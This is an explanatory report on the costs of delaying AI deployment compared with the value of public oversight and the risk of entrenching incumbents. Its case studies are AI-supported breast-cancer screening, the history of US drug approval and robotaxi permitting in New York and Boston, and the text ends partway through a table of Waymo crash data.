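# The cost of delaying AI deployment, weighed against public oversight and the power of incumbents

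## What delay costs, who decides and who gains

Delaying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means people go without the benefits its earlier use would have brought. Economists call a forgone benefit of this kind an opportunity cost. The idea comes up throughout AI governance, the field concerned with the laws, institutions and company practices that steer AI, because many of the field's proposals would cause delays. Supporters of speed point to delayed medical tools, self-driving cars and economic growth. Supporters of slowing down reply that delay gives researchers time to find dangers and the public time to decide, through its institutions, how companies may use the technology. Each side also accuses the other of serving companies or professions that already hold power.

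Deployment means making an AI system available for real use, as distinct from developing it. Delay can occur at either stage, and how much is lost depends a good deal on which one.

### Four kinds of delay

Slower development delays the technology itself. The debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and on pacing, which means deliberately slowing their improvement without stopping development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement did not slow development. An actual slowdown would push back every product that companies would have built on the models it held back. The cost of a slowdown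 would be very hard to estimate because nobody knows what an unbuilt model would have been good for.

In a withheld release, a developer keeps an existing model from the public or gives it only to selected users. OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls that rollout the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

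When a company needs a public authority's permission to deploy AI, the authority can delay deployment by refusing a permit or being slow to grant one. Some proposals limit the wait. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute pointed out that such a requirement is effective only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up.

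Time spent complying with rules is harder to see. The product is legal and needs nobody's approval, but the company must write documentation, pay for audits or change how it handles data before launching it. Much of the evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the studies of its cost. Frey and Presidente found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found that firms stored 26 per cent less data, but total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent because data is a small part of them. These figures don't measure how long products were delayed, and they miss any product that a firm decided not to launch.

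The distinction between permits and compliance can be unclear. In a 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Joshua Levine warns of rules that would require new approval whenever a company changes a model or uses it for a new task. Under such rules, a company that updates its model every few weeks would almost always be waiting for permission.

### Counting the cost

A simple formula gives the net cost of a delay:

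net cost = B × D × (1 − c) − H

B is the benefit per year of having the system in use, in lives, money or some other unit, and D is the length of the delay in years. c is the share of the lost benefit that people recover through faster adoption once the system arrives. H is the expected harm that the delay prevents, in the same unit as B. It is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by the reduction in its probability. The delay does more harm than good if the benefit that is never recovered, B × D × (1 − c), is greater than H.

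Suppose an AI system that helps hospitals set drug doses would save 1,000 lives a year, and a regulator delays it by two years for testing. The delay would lose 2,000 lives, but doctors trust the system more because of the tests, so hospitals adopt it faster than they otherwise would have, which recovers a quarter of the loss. The net loss is 1,000 × 2 × 0.75 = 1,500 lives, so the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 1,500 expected deaths.

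Suppose the regulator fears a hidden fault that would kill 20,000 people before anyone traced it, and that the tests would certainly find it. If the chance of such a fault is one in ten, H is 2,000 and the delay saves a net 500 lives. If the chance is one in twenty, H is 1,000 and the delay causes a net loss of 500 lives. Few people can tell a one-in-ten chance from a one-in-twenty chance in a technology nobody has used yet, so two people who agree on all of a system's benefits can still disagree about whether to delay it.

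The other inputs vary more than the formula suggests. Benefits usually start small because a new product has few users, so a two-year delay may lose less than two years of benefits at the full rate. But if the company gives up, the delay, D, never ends. Levine separates the short-run cost of regulation (running the rules, plus lost output) from the long-run cost of products that never appear. A longer delay also does not prevent proportionately more harm. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a one-month pause in AI development lowers total risk if it comes early but raises it if it starts after about the sixteenth month.

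Another Cato Institute essay calls the cost of strangling AI "incalculable", but its examples include self-driving cars and healthcare tools, where the deaths at stake are of a kind that researchers routinely count. If the cost were incalculable, neither side could say whether it was larger or smaller than the harm prevented.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who has them. In the hospital case, the patients whom faster adoption saves in year four are different people from those who died in year one, so the later gain does not compensate the dead or their families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk compares exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance each. Expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0 respectively, so the calculation favours the first option, which many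 people would find unfair because it concentrates the risk on one person.

Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the model, copy its behaviour or use a foreign rival's model, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software may have to wait. Commey's baseline calculation uses assumed rather than measured rates. A sophisticated attacker finds a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and a defender after about 1.43 years. After one year, the attacker has roughly a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute and the defender roughly 50 per cent, so immediate release would have helped the defender more. Commey warns that this result does not justify releasing everything, because casual wrongdoers have almost no other route and would gain nearly the full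 capability from a release.

The Stanford entry also separates risks that people choose to take from risks that others impose on them without their consent, and it argues that no weighing of probable outcomes captures the difference. The lack of consent counts against a company that launches a dangerous system, but it also counts against delay, because the patients who die while a regulator runs its tests did not agree to wait.

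The formula also treats every loss as if a later gain could make up for it, but some changes are permanent. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, and it is greatest when nobody can undo the choice. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis describes a narrower version, quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced the idea in 1974. It applies only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn something in the meantime. A pause during which nobody studies anything therefore has no quasi-option value, however dangerous the technology is.

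Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is irreversible because no company can recall the copies. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so the argument for waiting is weaker there, at least until other people depend on the model or it does lasting damage. Ordinary businesses can also benefit from keeping their options open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) shows that expecting much better AI soon can make a small trial or waiting more attractive to a firm, relative to full deployment today. In economists' fuller models of learning and irreversibility, the best speed of adoption depends on how fast people learn about the danger.

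### Who may decide

Public oversight means control by bodies answerable to the public, such as legislatures, regulators and courts, rather than self-regulation by companies. The argument for it is about who has the right to decide, and showing that a decision would do more good than harm doesn't settle that. Suppose a company correctly calculates that launching a system immediately would save 500 lives on balance. A critic can accept the calculation and still object that the company had no right to make the choice for everyone.

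*The Right to AI* (2025) bases this objection on democratic theory, arguing that people should have a part in decisions that affect them and that AI already shapes access to loans, university admissions and the political content people see. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* accepts that industries can usefully regulate themselves in some ways, but holds that only government can supply public input and accountability to anyone beyond shareholders. The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reflects the same concern for public input. Bloomberg covered it on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The signatories want a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, and Hardin (2026) quotes their conditions for lifting it in full in *Prominent Scientists,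 Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. They require both broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in", so proof of safety would not be enough on its own.

Consent need not be unanimous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that requiring unanimity would let any resident veto a neighbour's driving. In practice, consent has to mean decisions by institutions that voters can influence and correct, and those institutions may choose rapid deployment. A legislature that votes to allow driverless taxis is exercising public oversight as much as one that bans them, so the argument from consent supports delay only where public institutions have not yet had a chance to act.

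People disagree about whether they would use that chance. On a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, Tiedrich said that pauses don't work, and Goodman replied that AI companies want "a pause for governance". Such a pause helps only if governing follows. Critics raised this concern about the AI accord that President Trump promoted in 2026. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the accord leaves companies free to set the scope and scale of their own oversight, and Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

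### Who gains

An incumbent is an actor with an established position to protect. In disputes about AI, the word covers two groups with opposite interests: the leading AI companies, and the older industries and professions that AI threatens. The anti-incumbent argument is that a policy should be judged by whether it entrenches those who already have market or political power. People use this argument against both rapid AI deployment and delay.

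One worry about speed is that a fast, unregulated market settles around whoever is ahead. The leading developers expect the makers of the most capable models to capture most of the market, according to *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), and the cost of training, the shortage of good data and the competition for talent all keep newcomers out. Customers who have built their products around one company's model then find it expensive to leave, a mechanism that *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) formalises. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant suppliers, which sell both access to their models and applications that compete with their own customers. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Ramzanali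 and Wheeler want a law against such discrimination and do not ask for slower AI, so their evidence supports rules on access better than it supports delay.

The worry about delay is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes rules to serve itself rather than the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's general rule that "regulation is acquired by the industry". Large companies can afford compliance departments that their challengers often cannot. The R Street Institute describes how even groups with sincere concerns can contribute to capture by persuading lawmakers that a problem is urgent, after which industry lobbyists bend the resulting rules to raise their rivals' costs. A pause on frontier development could have a similar effect, because it would leave today's best models on sale while stopping challengers from training better ones.

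Europe's privacy law gives this worry some support. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, found that a week after enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors for visitors from the EU. Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. Rules can also put more of the burden on large firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that India's data protection law reserves its heaviest duties for the largest processors of data.

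Established industries and professions have their own reasons to favour delay. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists education, health care, financial services, law and the media among the interests that could lobby a central AI regulator, for instance to require that a licensed professional review all AI output in their field. Ball thinks this is a bigger danger than capture by technology companies, which in recent decades have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. Ball would still let these groups be heard, but argues that legislatures should weigh their interests against everyone else's because doing so is political work.

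Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy specialists for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The specialists' main concern was that AI companies would use their influence to get weak rules or none. This form of regulatory capture speeds up deployment. The charge that a policy serves incumbents therefore means little unless the critic says which incumbent it helps and how.

### Five questions for any delay

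1. What was delayed, and for how long? The fair comparison is with the date when the system would realistically have come into use, which may be later than the date its developer announced.
2. What did people forgo? This takes in the size of the benefit, the share they later recovered, and which people went without.
3. What did the time buy? It may have bought test results, repairs or a new law. Sometimes it bought nothing.
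4. Who gained? If the answer includes an incumbent, it matters whether that is an AI company or an older trade.
5. Who decided, and could the people who bore the consequences overrule or replace them?

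## Breast-cancer screening with AI, and the precedent of drug approval

Breast-cancer screening is one of the few uses of AI for which a randomised trial has measured the benefits patients miss while a health service delays adopting it. In European programmes, two radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. Almost every image is normal, and experienced breast radiologists are scarce. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain double reading. Software that did some of the reading would save time and might also find tumours that people overlook.

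### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested both possibilities. Between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI or to the usual two readings without it. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

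An interim analysis in 2023 covered the first 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not yet statistically significant, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Among all the women in the study, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this difference was significant.

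The main result took longer because it concerned interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported it in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
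| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms, share of women screened | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The researchers designed MASAI to show that screening with AI was not clearly worse than ordinary screening. AI would pass if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher. The estimated rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so AI passed narrowly. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026), which reproduces the Lancet's press release, presents the 12 per cent as a reduction that AI achieved. But 82 women had interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the ordinary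 screening group, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What a programme loses by waiting

At the Swedish rate, a programme that screens about 149,000 women has 1,000 cancers to find, counting those that screening detects and those that appear in the following two years. Without AI, radiologists have a sensitivity of 73.8 per cent and find 738 of them. With AI, at 80.5 per cent, they would find 805, so the programme seems to miss 67 cancers by waiting.

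The raw counts make that figure hard to interpret. The AI group had 420 cancers in all and the control group 355, although random assignment should have given them nearly equal numbers. Unless the difference is due to chance, the extra cancers must be ones that, without AI, would have been found after the two years of follow-up or never.

Among the same 149,000 women, screening with AI would find about 211 more cancers but result in only about 32 fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 92 fewer to 47 more. The other 180 or so are either cancers that would have appeared later or cases of overdiagnosis, in which doctors find and treat a tumour that would never have caused problems. Waiting therefore means later and harder treatment for some women, but spares others treatment they don't need. We can't tell from MASAI how many women are in each group. Reassuringly, sensitivity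 rose for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread and are more likely to be harmless.

A national estimate is even rougher. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, which prevents about 1,300 deaths, according to Cambridge University figures reported by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (张, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*). If prevented deaths rose in proportion to sensitivity, by 9 per cent, AI would save roughly 120 more lives a year. But no trial has measured deaths, and if the extra tumours AI finds are less dangerous than average, the true number is smaller.

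The saving in labour is more certain. Reading 1,000 women's scans twice takes 2,000 readings, and AI removed about 880 of them. Extra recalls for further tests could use up some of the time saved. Ilse Vejborg, who heads the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, estimates in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) that one follow-up examination takes as long as 30 to 50 readings. In MASAI's interim data, radiologists recalled two more women per 1,000 with AI. Examining them would take as long as 60 to 100 readings, so most of the saving remained.

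The years of testing also ruled out bad ways of using the technology. Vejborg describes a simulation on 114,421 old mammograms in which AI replaced radiologists entirely and matched their sensitivity, but false alarms rose from 2,107 women to 5,825. By 2023, MASAI had shown that AI with at least one radiologist avoided this problem. The wait from 2023 to 2026 produced a narrower finding, that the rise in detection did not come with a large rise in interval cancers. A programme that adopted the Swedish method in 2023 would have had more than two extra years of benefit, and the final results would have supported its decision.

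### Who adopted AI and who still waits

Transpara already had European and US clearance as a medical device, so the programmes that are still waiting could legally buy AI. The delay comes from public health services deciding whether to change how they screen.

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, started using Transpara in November 2021 to reduce radiologists' workload, before MASAI had any results. Buying and installing the system took three months. The region relied on the work on old mammograms, by a team that included the software's founder. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared the year before the change with the year after. Readings fell by 33.5 per cent and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women.

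The invasive share of those cancers also fell, from 84.9 to 79.6 per cent, so about half of the additional cancers were in situ. Women in the second year had generally gone longer since their last mammogram, which gave tumours more time to develop and further weakens the comparison. In February 2026, more than four years after adoption, Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next thing to measure. Copenhagen got the benefits sooner by adopting AI early, but it did not answer the main safety question any faster than the trial did.

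Several other Danish and Swedish programmes have adopted AI, mainly because they lack staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. In Germany, the PRAIM study followed 463,094 women as radiologists used AI in ordinary practice. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with about the same number of recalls. Yet Christiane Kuhl, a radiologist at Aachen University Hospital, says in AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe?* that the German programme neither encourages AI interpretation nor accepts it in place of a radiologist. In the same article, the researcher Katalinic argues that PRAIM and MASAI justify ending double human reading.

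European guidance falls between these positions. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (July 2026 version) suggest adding AI to two radiologists but advise against using it with only one. They rate the evidence for both suggestions as very low certainty. MASAI tested neither option exactly, since it used one radiologist for most images and two for the riskiest. The option the guidelines favour gives up most of the labour saving. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* reports that Italian screening societies have proposed going further than the European advice, partly to free staff for other work. Norway is running its own study, and Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

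Britain has chosen to run a second large trial. A 2021 review for the UK National Screening Committee concluded that the evidence did not justify using AI, and the committee's *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023) announced a study to provide the missing evidence. Its *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* distinguishes tests that find the same range of disease as before from tests that find a different range. The second kind requires a new weighing of benefits and harms, a need illustrated by the extra in-situ cancers found in Copenhagen.

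The British trial, EDITH, started 19 months late, and the delay produced no data on patients. The government announced the trial in February 2025, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting date. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it began on 23 November 2026. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), about 30 centres will randomly assign each clinic day to ordinary screening, to AI as a second reader, or to AI that sorts images by risk. The researchers will analyse interval cancers only after a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. If recruitment takes three years, that analysis will come around the end of 2032.

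EDITH should fill gaps in the Swedish evidence. MASAI covered one country, one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and it collected no data on ethnicity, as a radiologist observes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The British researchers will compare several AI systems, report results by ethnic group and calculate costs. Two-thirds of the 660,000 participants will have AI-assisted screening. They are only about 7 per cent of the roughly 6.3 million women Britain will screen over three years, so most women will not benefit from the trial's AI even if it works.

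The incumbents here would be radiologists, whose work AI partly replaces. There is little evidence that they caused the delay. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The warning may serve the profession's interests, but the shortage is real, and AI would relieve overworked radiologists.

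### Harm after adoption

Early adoption can weaken the skills that human checks depend on. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

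Wrong advice from AI can also mislead radiologists. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

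A programme could miss cancers if its radiologists stopped checking the screenings that AI rates low-risk. In Copenhagen, radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 such screenings. All 14 were new or had changed since the previous mammogram, which the radiologists could see and the software could not. The MASAI trial offers limited reassurance about radiologists' skills in the long run, because its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and had trained before AI arrived. Results may also be worse in a hospital than in a trial. Radiologists at a breast unit in Derby found that AI recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers than human readers did, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*.

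### The two errors of a drug regulator

Economists made the case against waiting decades ago, when they studied drug approval. A regulator can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless, or by holding back one that works. Demanding stronger proof makes the first error rarer and the second more common, unless companies run bigger trials, which take longer and cost more. Regulators have reason to fear the first error more, because people can often identify the patients an approved drug injured but rarely those who died waiting for a good one.

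Until 1962, American law required drug companies to show only that a new drug was safe. They could start selling it after a fixed period if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that a new drug works and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

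*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Sam Peltzman, 1973) estimated what this law cost patients. The number of new drugs fell from around 40 a year in the decade before it to around 16 a year afterwards. If the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, those that still reached the market should have held their sales better as doctors gained experience with them, but Peltzman saw little sign of this. He estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their medicines.

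Two facts weaken the estimate. Drug innovation also slowed in Britain, which had no such law at the time, though Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found a steeper fall in the United States. Regulation therefore explains only part of the American decline. Sales are a poor measure of whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway and their doctors credit the drug. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market before 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, though doctors had been prescribing many of them for years.

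A later reform made it possible to measure the effects of speeding up drug approval. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, valued the faster access at 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. On these figures, faster access gained between 2.5 and 5.5 life-years for each one lost. However, the gain is an economic benefit converted into life-years, and the loss leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

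Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be for each disease, given how deadly it is, to minimise the total expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, stricter than the existing rule.

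The same reasoning applies to mammography. Women who wait for AI still have a good service if two radiologists already read every image. But a health service with too few radiologists to read images promptly should accept weaker evidence for AI, because the alternative for its patients is much worse.

### Hurried reviews and trusted approval

Critics of faster approval point to safety problems under the deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA decisions bunched in the last weeks before a deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the final two months as for drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8. After FDA staff disputed some of the data, the researchers corrected it and kept their conclusion. The findings are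 stronger evidence against rushing to meet a deadline than against fast review in general, since an agency with more reviewers can be both quick and careful.

Mary Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) found that shorter drug reviews led to more reports of serious side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. Grabowski and Wang found no significant link between review time and serious side effects in a 2008 study of the same reform. The disagreement is hard to settle because the FDA speeds up reviews of drugs for the most serious diseases, and patients with those diseases are the most likely to fall ill or die whatever they take.

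Another reply is that approval creates part of the benefit that delay appears to destroy. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how buyers who can't tell good products from bad will pay only for average quality, which drives away sellers of good products. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who led the deadline study, applies similar reasoning to medicine in *Confidence Games*, arguing that doctors prescribe an unfamiliar drug partly because they trust the agency that vetted it. If so, it's a mistake to estimate the harm from delay by assuming that an unapproved drug would have found as many users as an approved one. The size of this effect is uncertain, and it doesn't justify prolonging a review once trust is secure.

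Drug approval can also protect incumbent drug companies. In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990) found that FDA regulation sharply reduced research productivity at small American firms, while the largest firms gained sales because competition weakened.

### From drugs to general-purpose AI

Some people have proposed a similar licence for frontier models, and Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on required experiments, and find that it fits frontier AI badly in several ways. The first is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule, but developers update a model, and other companies build it into their own products.

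Even mammography software changes after it has been tested. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and Copenhagen has since moved to a 2.1 version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. It found no improvement for interval cancers. A regulator could reasonably accept the update on that evidence, because everyone agrees on what the software is for and how to score it.

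There is no such agreement for a general-purpose model. The mammography program has one task and one group of patients, and its endpoint, the outcome used to measure success in a trial, is the number of interval cancers. The risk score below which one radiologist is enough is its nearest equivalent to a dose. A chatbot's users may ask for legal advice in the morning and computer code in the afternoon, so a trial of one use reveals little about the other. Doctors do prescribe approved drugs for unapproved purposes, but they are trained to make that decision for the patient, while most people use AI models without any such intermediary.

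Drugs and AI also differ in whom they harm. A drug's side effects usually fall on the patient who takes it hoping to benefit, while someone who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers harms people who never used the model. Carpenter and Ezell count risks that spread in this way among the reasons drug approval is a poor fit for AI.

Rare disasters are also hard to rule out by testing. If a harm never occurs in n independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability at about 3/n. MASAI's AI group had roughly 53,000 women, so a side effect that none of them suffered could still affect about 1 woman in 17,700. That may be good enough for a screening programme. But if a model answers a billion questions a day, a failure in one answer per million would mean a thousand failures daily, and attackers would search for the questions that cause them.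 Proposals to test frontier models as aviation authorities test aircraft face the same difficulty.

Parts of the comparison with drug approval apply to AI. Regulators could license particular uses, as they already do for medical software. For each use, they could apply the reasoning of Isakov and colleagues and accept weaker evidence where people have no good alternative. Licensing by use would not cover dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with cyberattacks.

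Under the proposed CAISI evaluations of frontier models, a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. American drug law had a similar rule before 1962, although the FDA could at least refuse an unsafe drug. Such a rule limits the delay, even if the agency has checked little by the deadline.

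## Robotaxis in New York and Boston

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By June 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities, according to Popa's *New York City has defeated Waymo* (2026). New York and Boston were not among them. The main obstacle in these two cities has been opposition from people who drive for a living, whereas health services that put off AI mammography mostly wanted better evidence.

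### New York's permits and bills

A company needs permits from both the state and the city to test self-driving cars in New York City. State law also requires a person in the car who is ready to take over, according to the city transportation department's page *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. To carry paying passengers, the company also needs a licence from the taxi commission. Waymo got its first city permit on 22 August 2025, according to Gothamist's *New York City gives self-driving taxi firm Waymo the green light* (2025). The permit covered eight cars, without passengers, in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn. The city also required Waymo to report data, according to MeriTalk SLG.

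In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a pilot of commercial driverless taxis everywhere in the state except New York City. Towns could opt in, and each company would pay a $1 million fee. She withdrew the plan on 19 February, and the legislature never voted on it. Her spokesperson said talks with "stakeholders, including in the legislature" had shown too little support. But Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) quotes an opponent in the Assembly who said she and her colleagues had not yet discussed the plan together.

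The withdrawal caused less delay than the headlines suggested. According to New York State's *Transportation, Economic Development and Environmental Conservation Article VII Legislation Memorandum in Support*, the pilot would have begun a year after enactment and ended on 1 April 2028. If the legislature had passed it in spring 2026, companies could have offered service for about one year, starting in spring 2027, so nobody has yet missed a ride because of the withdrawal.

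Testing also stopped after Waymo's city permit expired on 31 March 2026 and the state's authority to approve tests expired the next day. Waymo could still drive its cars manually to collect data, according to West Side Spirit's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*. The final budget bill, the New York State Legislature's *S. 9008--C* (2026), extended the state's authority to April 2028 but left out the taxi pilot. In September, no company had approval for driverless service anywhere in the state, and Waymo had not regained its city permit, according to Jefferson's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (2026).

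One bill in the New York legislature would ban robotaxis outright. Another, the State Assembly's *A. 11500* (2026), would allow driverless cars in Albany and Rensselaer counties until July 2028. Both will lapse at the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends, unless it passes them first.

### Boston waits for the state

Waymo has tested cars in Boston with people at the wheel. In 2025 city councillors proposed an ordinance that would have required a study of driverless cars and a human safety operator in every one. But the state will probably set the rules, according to MASSterList, a Massachusetts political newsletter.

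Two Massachusetts bills, H 3634 and S 2379, would create a framework for driverless services. Industry supports them and unions oppose them. By February 2026 the bills had spent almost a year in committee (Agency Checklists, 2026). Governor Maura Healey's administration had also planned to legalise driverless ride-hailing through an economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act, but dropped the provision in the spring after its economic development secretary met labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises the Boston Globe's report of this decision, which appeared only at the end of November.

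The union represents more than 70,000 drivers. They had voted to organise only in May (Adame, 2026, *‘This affects our income’*). In October, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in neighbouring Cambridge and warned a transportation committee about jobs and safety (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*). Waymo still has no permission to run driverless taxis in Boston.

The governor's office made the decision in both states, so voters can hold someone responsible. But each office dropped its plan after talks with organised groups and before legislators had voted, so public oversight was weak.

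### Waymo's safety record

The most detailed peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It compares the crash rates of Waymo cars driving without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. The researchers calculated the human rates from police reports, then adjusted them for the streets Waymo uses and for injuries not reported to police.

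| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, all types | 85% |
| Any injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
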